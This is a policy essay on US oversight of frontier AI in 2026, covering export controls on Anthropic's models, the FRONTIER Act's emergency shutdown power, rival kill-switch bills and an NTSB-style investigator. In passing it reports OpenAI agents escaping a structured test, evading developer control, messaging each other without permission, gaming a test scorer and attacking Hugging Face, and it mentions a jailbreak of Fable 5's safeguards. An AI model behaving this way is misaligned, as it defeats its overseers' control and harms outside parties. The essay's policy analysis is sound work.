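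The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That week its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first case before them, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The charter gives the Force 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

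Very little of this arrangement legally binds a company.

| Measure | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Agencies set up tests, an access framework and a clearinghouse | Binds agencies; companies may decline to take part |
| Access framework | Developers show covered models to the government before release | Voluntary |
| Joint Commitment | Six companies adopt internal controls and accept outside assessments | No means of enforcement |
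| The Force's warning | Developers report incidents without delay | The Force had made no rules as of mid-October |
| Export-control letter | The company named in it obtains a licence before giving foreigners access to a model | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties |

The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. A Just Security article explains that Trump could not have imposed licensing through this order, because he would have needed a new or existing statute to authorize it, and the order invokes none.

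### How the influence has worked in practice

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Shortly after its release, researchers, reportedly at Amazon, found a way past those safeguards to the model's hacking abilities. Lutnick's letter then required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

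The letter shows how quickly the executive can act and how few people need to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have had a say in an ordinary licence application. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments.

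Lawyers doubt that the letter was legal. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that authority. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country.

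The government could answer that access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own system on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

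On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and four days later he lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for security problems and fix them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fortune (2026) quoted a Commerce spokesman as saying the department had worked diligently to keep America's lead in AI while safeguarding its security. The episode was short, and Mayer Brown saw a factual basis for concern. But every customer lost both models for more than two weeks over a flaw whose severity Anthropic disputed throughout, and the company accepted new obligations that no legislature had considered.

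OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without needing a letter, and said it did so at the government's request. On the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos 5, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" on social media. The general release followed on 9 July, after the administration approved it. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route. That remark makes it hard to call the route voluntary in the ordinary sense.

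Critics on the left and right both concluded that the arrangement is a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the executive may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly over Mythos. But it objects that outsiders cannot tell a legitimate restriction from a corrupt one. An administration could secretly name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

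The access framework has made this worry more pressing, because the White House reviewed it with leading AI companies on 4 August and then declined to publish it. Forlini (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear whether the text was final. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy. The administration had still not released the framework by 13 October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers or who may read it.

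Some secrecy is defensible, since publishing a hacking test would tell attackers what officials look for and let developers train their models to pass it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

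The clearinghouse for software flaws raises a related worry because the NSA, which protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, can benefit from a flaw that stays secret. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* objects that, because the order does not require public disclosure, the NSA and the other agencies involved could decide whether and when anyone repairs a flaw. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs but sets no deadline.

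### Whether secrecy and informal permission reinforce themselves

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks these episodes belong to a single process. In *Locked Down*, an essay published the day after the White House withheld the framework, he grants that the officials involved are mostly reacting to real dangers, but he objects that each reaction makes the next one easier.

In Leicht's account, the process begins when officials ask, without a clear legal basis, to take part in decisions that affect security. Developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Since no developer refuses, it never becomes clear whether officials could have compelled them. Leicht thinks that after the Fable 5 controls, no sane developer will risk simply releasing a frontier model again.

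Early access increases this influence. Once the NSA sees models before anyone else, its staff will realise that they could intervene. They can delay a release without forbidding anything, by running their tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday.

Secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to take over the work. When the thresholds and test results are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and security clearances for the next task. Doing that task gives them more knowledge that others lack, which strengthens their claim to the one after it. The Pentagon's planned reporting system could have the same effect if it becomes the main place where incident reports go.

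Leicht expects restrictions to go too far at first, then ease after protests without disappearing entirely. The Fable 5 controls fit this pattern fairly well. They lasted 18 days, but Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity was a condition of ending them. He also thinks this kind of control could last longer than past attempts to contain a technology, because frontier AI depends on large data centres and advanced chips, which a government can monitor. The government could also use the best models to watch everyone trying to catch up.

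Accelerationists, who want AI to develop and spread quickly, have their own reasons to object. Companies and foreign customers cannot plan around secret guidance. Officials accepted Fable 5 because its safeguards block dangerous requests, but an open-weight model could never pass on those grounds, because anyone can download it and train such safeguards away. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limiting releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models.

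People who worry mainly about catastrophic failures have different reasons to object to a closed response. Outside researchers were able to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Leicht fears that an "underequipped and overconfident" intelligence agency might investigate the next incident instead, and that outside experts would be unable to see the evidence or reach the officials in charge. An administration that wants the strongest models in use might also play down a safety problem, and nobody could correct it if the process were closed.

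Leicht sees the beginnings of a coalition between these groups. They agree on who should not hold the power alone, but they would disagree once they had to decide how to use it. Accelerationists mostly want fewer restrictions on release, while many safety advocates want stricter ones, provided someone they trust sets them.

Defenders of the arrangement can answer that the alternatives are worse. Leicht grants much of this. When officials ask whether criminals could break a model's safeguards or a foreign state could steal the model, developers can only reply that it would take time or is not very likely, and he does not expect a government to accept such answers about a weapon. The administration also has a record of backing down. It lifted the Fable 5 controls and let GPT-5.6 go on general sale within weeks, and Trump refused the draft order that gave the government more time to examine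 models. Companies do not always give way either. Anthropic has fought the Department of War in court over its designation as a supply chain risk.

When a Republican congressman asked whether Congress should look at the policies of Kessler's bureau instead of funding more enforcement, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president likewise praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. Informal arrangements are easier to adjust than statutes, and officials are still learning what these models can do.

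These replies justify executive action better than they justify how it has worked in practice. The quick reversals show that officials respond to pressure, but that pressure came through negotiations that outsiders could not follow, with companies large enough to negotiate. A small developer in Anthropic's position would have had fewer meetings in Washington and less money to keep operating while it waited. The administration could also stay flexible without secrecy, by publishing the access framework now and revising it as soon as next month.

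Leicht does not think anyone can defeat the case for security control outright, so he looks for ways to share the power. He would keep civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, protect whistleblowers, and develop outside evaluators who test models better than the NSA does, so that the security agencies can no longer claim to be the only experts. Above all, he wants Congress to pass a law soon, even if it is minimal and imperfect. Legislators who wait for a disaster tend to give the executive more power, as they did with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

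## The case for a civilian agency with time-limited emergency powers

A law of the kind Leicht wants could both give a civilian department the power to stop a dangerous model and limit that power. In 2026, US law gave officials no obvious way to halt OpenAI's agents, yet they restricted other models that summer through a letter and private requests with no fixed end date. If Congress does nothing, officials will probably keep restricting models this way, with no rule for when to stop.

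Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, adds that private auditors can fail, so the government must always keep the authority to act when they do. A civilian department also has fewer reasons for secrecy than the NSA.

The most developed proposal is H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. Most of the bill concerns reporting and auditing, but Section 8 contains the emergency power.

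Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees it as a strength of the bill that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock and his co-author Winter had declined to recommend new emergency powers because they feared abuse. Bullock was praising the whole bill rather than Section 8 in particular, but his praise suggests that people who distrust emergency powers may accept them if they are limited enough.

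### What Section 8 allows

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available.
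- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning by its developer.

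If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary may suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. The order can apply only to certain users or purposes, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. It also covers modified versions of the model, and later models that learn in substantial part from its outputs.

The finding must be in writing and give the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, staff must first apply them to the model and attach the results. The order must describe the conduct that creates the danger, any repair that would remove it, and the criteria for lifting the restriction. Once the company meets those criteria, or the danger passes for another reason, the Secretary must lift the order. The Secretary has 14 days to answer a company's request to lift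 it.

These requirements mainly guard against permission that depends on an official's discretion. Anthropic made new promises in exchange for the end of the Fable 5 controls, but under Section 8 the Secretary would have had to state at the start the conditions for ending them. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none can skip the technical assessment.

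The time limits guard against temporary powers that outlast the emergency. In urgent cases, the Secretary can issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another one against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A final order requires a full written finding and ends after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't cap the number of renewals, so an order could last for years if the Secretary kept making new findings and the courts kept accepting them.

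A company can challenge a provisional order at a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The Secretary must show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The company can then test the evidence, which weakens the advantage an official gets from exclusive information. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision, so the hearing is not independent.

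The company can then go to the federal district court in Washington, DC, which must set a schedule within ten days of the filing. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that gives officials considerable leeway. Appeals go to the federal appeals court in the same city.

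Court review and publication both limit secrecy. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, and must justify any redactions. Within three days of issuing any emergency order, the Secretary must send it to four congressional committees, with its stated basis and any technical assessment. These documents must be unclassified as far as practicable, though the Secretary can add a classified annex. A report on all use of the power is due every six months. Congress would therefore see some of the evidence without asking for it.

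Provisional orders have much weaker checks. The Secretary does not have to publish them, and until a final order replaces one, courts can review it only if the company claims that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A Secretary could impose a restriction for 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 controls, and let it lapse without ever facing a court challenge on other grounds. Congress would know about the restriction and the company could discuss it publicly, but neither could make a judge examine the Secretary's reasons.

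Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office presents this clause as covering every federal actor. A company could sue to block any other federal restriction imposed because of such a risk. The clause addresses both discretionary permission and secrecy, since it closes off informal routes that have no published criteria or reports to Congress.

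However, it depends on the reason an official gives. The Commerce Department could still send an export-control letter and justify it as a way to keep technology from foreign militaries. A private request would be even harder to challenge, because a company that has chosen to cooperate, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, is unlikely to sue.

The penalties are large enough to matter even to a frontier developer. A company that violates an order faces penalties of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately, and anyone who wilfully violates one faces up to ten years in prison. If the Attorney General sues to enforce a final order, the company cannot challenge the order's validity in that case. Because the penalties make the power effective without limiting it, their fairness depends on the earlier checks.

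Nothing in Section 8 prevents a government from using AI systems to carry out orders that human officials might refuse. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

### An order from start to finish

Suppose the Act is in force and the Commerce Department has licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private auditors that would assess the largest developers. An IVO then discovers that a public model's safeguards no longer stop it from giving out unpublished information that would help with a biological weapon. Each step below happens at or near the latest time the Act allows.

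| Date (2029) | What happens | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | It must refer the case within 72 hours |
| 4 March | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary | The Secretary must consider an order but need not issue one |
| 5 March | The Secretary serves a provisional order blocking biology requests from the public | The order takes effect at once |
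| 8 March | Congress receives the order | Three days after it was issued |
| 15 March | The developer applies for a hearing | Last day to apply, ten days after service |
| 14 April | The Secretary upholds the order | Decision due within 30 days |
| 18 April | The Secretary issues and publishes a final order | The provisional order would have lapsed on 19 April |
| 20 April | The developer sues | The court must set a schedule by 30 April |
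| 1 June | The developer installs a new filter and asks the Secretary to lift the order | Answer due by 15 June |
| 15 June | The Secretary refuses because the filter still misses some dangerous requests | The refusal must be in writing |
| 17 July | The final order expires | 90 days after it was issued |

The restriction lasts 134 days, and for the first 44 of them the developer cannot bring an ordinary court challenge. The developer could shorten that period by applying for a hearing sooner, because a provisional order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. If the Secretary ruled on 20 March, the provisional order would end on 27 March unless a final order had replaced it. To keep the restriction beyond 17 July, the Secretary would need to make a new finding before that date, and the renewal could last until 15 October at most.

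### Whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify

The breach involved the kind of conduct the Act describes. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. Because Section 8 covers internal use, an order could also have applied to the unreleased research model, provided OpenAI had used enough computing power to train it.

It is much less clear that the breach met the test of scale. No injuries were reported, and no published account suggests damage close to $1 billion. The agents mostly copied things, and a copied code repository may not count as damaged or lost property, even though the Act's definition of property includes intangibles.

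But the definition concerns risk, so the Secretary would not have to wait for the damage. On 20 July, when the two companies matched their findings, the Secretary could have argued that hundreds of cooperating agents with stolen credentials might next enter a system whose failure would cost billions. OpenAI could have answered that its agents were trying to fool a test's scorer, and that a hypothetical attack on a more valuable target was not a "material" risk. The Secretary might have been able to justify a provisional order. A final order would have been difficult to justify after 25 July, because OpenAI had by then halted all training and use of the research model. An order in force would have covered modified versions of the model, perhaps including the one OpenAI found still running on 29 July.

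The Act's reporting duty would probably have helped more than its emergency power. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe one has occurred, and loss of control counts as one with no minimum level of harm. If OpenAI had recognised the compromise it found on 5 July as a loss of control, it would have had to report it to the government by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI might not have recognised it as one, because the Act does not define loss of control. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, has since sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

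### Other proposals for a shutdown power

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that the bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Large AI companies would also have to maintain the technical ability to stop their models and cut off users. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, although a shutdown order is of little use if the company cannot carry it out quickly.

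Lieu's bill sets a lower threshold for harm, at ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage from conduct that the developer or operator did not intend. Even without any harm, an incident would also qualify if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction or concealed what it was doing, or if there was a loss of control. But the incident must already have occurred, so in the biological weapon example, Homeland Security could not act on the auditor's discovery alone. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a broader power than the bill's text does, one over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm".

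The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped from a structured test, so the company could argue that the Hugging Face breach was exempt. The government could reply that an attack on an outside company is no longer part of a test. Congress should settle that question in the bill, since several of the 2026 control incidents began in tests.

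An order under Lieu's bill has no expiry date. It must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and Lieu argues that officials would restrict a model first and shut it down only as a last resort. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it would have to wait for a final order. Lieu's bill therefore lets a judge examine an order sooner, but leaves it to the company to get the order lifted. Lieu also cites polling in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability, but supporting that requirement is different from supporting a cabinet secretary's power to order a shutdown.

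Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would first have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. The draft, as described in Kyrylenko's *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (2026), sets the bar for a catastrophe at about the same level as the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the bill already before Congress. A company that expects to receive such orders has an interest in making them hard to obtain, although requiring a judge's approval would also protect its competitors from a politically motivated Secretary.

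In November, three House members announced a broader plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and California released its own recommendations the same week. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, argues that the new federal and Californian proposals would allow emergency shutdowns without defining what evidence should trigger one. It also raises the question of whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedures. That question also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which defines its trigger but does not require a rehearsal.

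| Proposal | Who could stop a model, and when | Main limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Orders last 45 or 90 days; court review follows a final order | Introduced 23 July; referred to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Homeland Security Secretary, after an incident has occurred | Response must be proportionate; early court review, but no expiry date | Introduced 23 July; in committee |
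| Anthropic's draft | The government, if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | A judge must agree first | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic promised to revise part of it |
| House plans of November | Officials, through an emergency shutdown power | Undefined triggers and weak oversight, in Bureau of AI's view | Outline released 19 November |

None of these proposals is law. LegiScan lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral on 23 July, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Lieu's bill as in committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators from both parties were preparing their own safety bill that month (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting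 guardrails* (2026) identified President Trump's opposition to regulation as one of the obstacles.

### Objections and replies

Some people will think that a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is too high. An AI agent that shuts down a small hospital or empties thousands of bank accounts could do terrible harm without reaching it. Defenders can reply that a high threshold limits the emergency powers to exceptional cases, that police, courts and product regulators can deal with smaller harms, and that the Secretary only has to show a risk of harm on that scale. This answer is reasonable for misuse and ordinary malfunctions, but weaker for control incidents, where the early signs may look minor and the eventual scale is hard to predict.

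A high threshold also limits the protection that Section 8 gives companies. Its ban on using other federal powers applies only when officials act because of an *imminent catastrophic* risk. If they are worried about a lesser danger, they can still rely on export controls and private requests, with the same problems as in 2026. Lowering the threshold would bring more cases under the Act's safeguards, but it would also give the Secretary more occasions to use the emergency power. Congress could avoid this trade-off by extending the ban to all safety-based restrictions while keeping the emergency power narrow.

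ARI would prefer to rely less on emergency powers. In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government, with mandatory independent audits. If those standards worked, officials would rarely need an emergency order. The letter does not specify what the standards should contain, and Winter and Bullock think nobody can yet answer that question well.

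The computing threshold may be a more serious problem than the casualty threshold. King warns that better algorithms could let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and the Act lets officials raise that number but not lower it. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The Secretary would have no power under Section 8 over such a model, however dangerous it was. King suggests letting officials move the threshold in either direction and adding a test based on what a model can do. These changes seem necessary for the Act to cover the models its sponsors had in mind.

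Another objection is that a single political appointee makes the decision. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but can overrule that person. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms every other Under Secretary of Commerce. The essay attributes the missing vote to an earlier draft, which gave the same work to the director of CAISI. Congress could easily require Senate confirmation, but that alone would not give the Under Secretary a veto.

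Supporters can answer that the Senate confirms the Secretary, and that one named official can act quickly and cannot blame a committee afterwards. They can also point out that the Commerce Secretary restricted Fable 5 without any of the Act's safeguards, so Section 8 would constrain an official who already exercises a similar power. This is a good argument for passing the Act instead of leaving things as they are, but it is weaker against a version that requires a second official or a judge to agree.

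Anthropic's court-first approach would provide that second decision-maker, but it would be somewhat slower. Judges can issue emergency orders within days or even hours, but the government would have to assemble technical evidence during an attack. A compromise would let the Secretary act immediately and require a judge to approve the order within a week or so. That would also close the gap in the review of provisional orders.

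A judge could not help, however, if the Secretary refused to act. An auditor must report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary can ignore the referral, perhaps to protect a favoured company. The Act requires notice to Congress when the Secretary issues an order, but not when the Secretary declines to issue one. State attorneys general who have signed up to receive referrals would learn of the auditor's warning but could not issue an emergency order themselves.

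The last objection is that no order can recall a model whose weights are already public. Section 8 binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. Someone who downloaded the weights independently is not bound, and a foreign laboratory would have little reason to obey in any case. An order could stop the developer from distributing more copies or improved versions, but existing copies, including stolen ones, would keep working.

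Supporters can reply that the power still covers the models most likely to require intervention. The strongest models currently run on their developers' own machines, and the best open-weight models are some months behind them. Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that Congress should act soon because advanced closed-weight models are already hacking other companies. Section 8 also lets the Secretary intervene during development, before a company releases the model. For an open-weight model, that may be the only time an order could work, so officials would need to recognise the danger before release.

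## The case for an independent investigator that cannot regulate

An emergency order can stop a dangerous model, but someone still has to find out why the model became dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the auditors and decide which models to restrict. If a model it had not restricted caused a disaster, mistakes by its own staff might have contributed, and the department would be badly placed to investigate them.

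Companies would be careful about what they told an investigator that could penalise them. An engineer who admits to dismissing an alert helps other companies avoid the same mistake, but also gives a regulator grounds for a penalty. The United States avoids this problem in aviation by assigning accident inquiries to a body that cannot fine an airline or ground its planes. Such a body is also hard to abuse, because companies don't need its permission to operate and so have little reason to seek its favour, and because it publishes most of what it learns.

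### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 Congress moved it out of the department, reasoning that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from any other federal agency. The department writes safety rules and, through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), runs air traffic control, so an accident may expose the department's own failures.

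NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes how, in January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the plane. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers. It also found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed, a conclusion that an investigator employed by the FAA would have had to reach about colleagues.

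The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The board can subpoena documents and witnesses. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General concludes that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, in which case the FBI takes the lead.

The board also depends on the companies it investigates. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and often the pilots' union to join as "parties", and their specialists help examine the wreckage and interpret the data. A party cannot send lawyers or insurers, and it cannot release information without permission. It may propose findings, but only the board decides the probable cause. When Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of the Alaska Airlines investigation in June 2024, the board cut off the company's access to further information. However,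 the parties are often defendants in lawsuits over the same accident, which gives them a reason to steer investigators toward someone else's mistakes.

Federal law reduces that incentive somewhat by barring the use of the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from the accident. Courts admit the staff's factual reports, so victims can still use the facts, but they have to prove fault themselves.

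At the end of an investigation, the board publishes recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. The Transportation Secretary must answer each one addressed to the department within 90 days and explain any refusal. By the NTSB's count, recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That is an impressive record for voluntary compliance, even though the figure somewhat overstates it, because the board itself decides when to close a recommendation and the count excludes those still open. In September 2025, 1,143 recommendations were open, according to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

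The NTSB is fairly small. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 the year before. It requested $145 million for operations in 2027, plus a one-time $42 million to move its headquarters. The operating request is more than 14 times what CAISI, the government's AI testing body, receives. An AI investigator could probably operate on much less, since the NTSB opens more than 1,300 domestic cases a year. Staff complete most of them, and the board members adopted only 18 investigation reports in 2025.

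Slow investigations would be a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. The Alaska Airlines investigation took more than 17 months, and a frontier developer might replace the model under investigation in that time. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, as it did 14 times in 2025, and an AI investigator would need to do so routinely.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

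The NTSB mostly investigates after an accident. To learn about mistakes that almost caused one, the United States asks pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics to report them voluntarily to NASA, which has no power over anyone's licence.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The FAA opened a reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA took over running the programme, and the FAA continued to pay for it.

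The terms of protection are precise. The FAA may not use a report to NASA in an enforcement case unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
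- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

NASA stamps the date on the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it, so the pilot can prove they reported in time. Analysts remove identifying details from the rest before adding it to a public database, and they alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards. NASA has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, researchers cannot use the reports to calculate how often a mistake happens.

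A similar system might have helped before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages without permission. An uneasy engineer could have written to a neutral host without accusing the company of anything, and the host could then have asked other developers whether their agents did the same.

But anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, whereas thousands of crews fly similar planes on similar routes. A description of an unusual test might identify the company and even the team. The host might have to keep the reports confidential and publish only general warnings. Engineers would also have to trust it not to pass their names to a regulator or an employer. CAISI has suitable expertise, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, and the FRONTIER Act would give that department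 the power to penalise developers. A safe harbour for companies that report incidents would not necessarily protect the engineer who made the mistake.

### The rise and end of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its part-time members came from federal agencies and private companies. They reviewed major cyber incidents and published lessons, but they could not issue subpoenas and relied on companies to cooperate.

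The board's best-known inquiry was into Microsoft. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. They forged login credentials using a digital signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. In its 2024 report, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called the company's security culture "inadequate".

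The board also helped correct the public record. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key. The company later realised that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside body asking questions, the mistaken account might have stood much longer. In June 2024, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report, which suggests that a careful public finding can influence even a very large company.

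The board had weaknesses from the start. Biden ordered it to begin with the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered government networks through a software update, but it never reviewed that attack. Some of its members also worked for competitors of the companies under review. Its deputy chair, a Google executive, had to stand aside from the Microsoft inquiry.

In January 2025, at the start of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The board existed only by executive order, so ending its work required no vote in Congress.

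An AI investigator would need a statute, but a statute does not guarantee that every board seat will be filled. *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the NTSB would be down to three of its five members unless someone joined by 2 October. A board's independence also depends on how easily a president can dismiss its members.

### What outside investigators could learn at OpenAI

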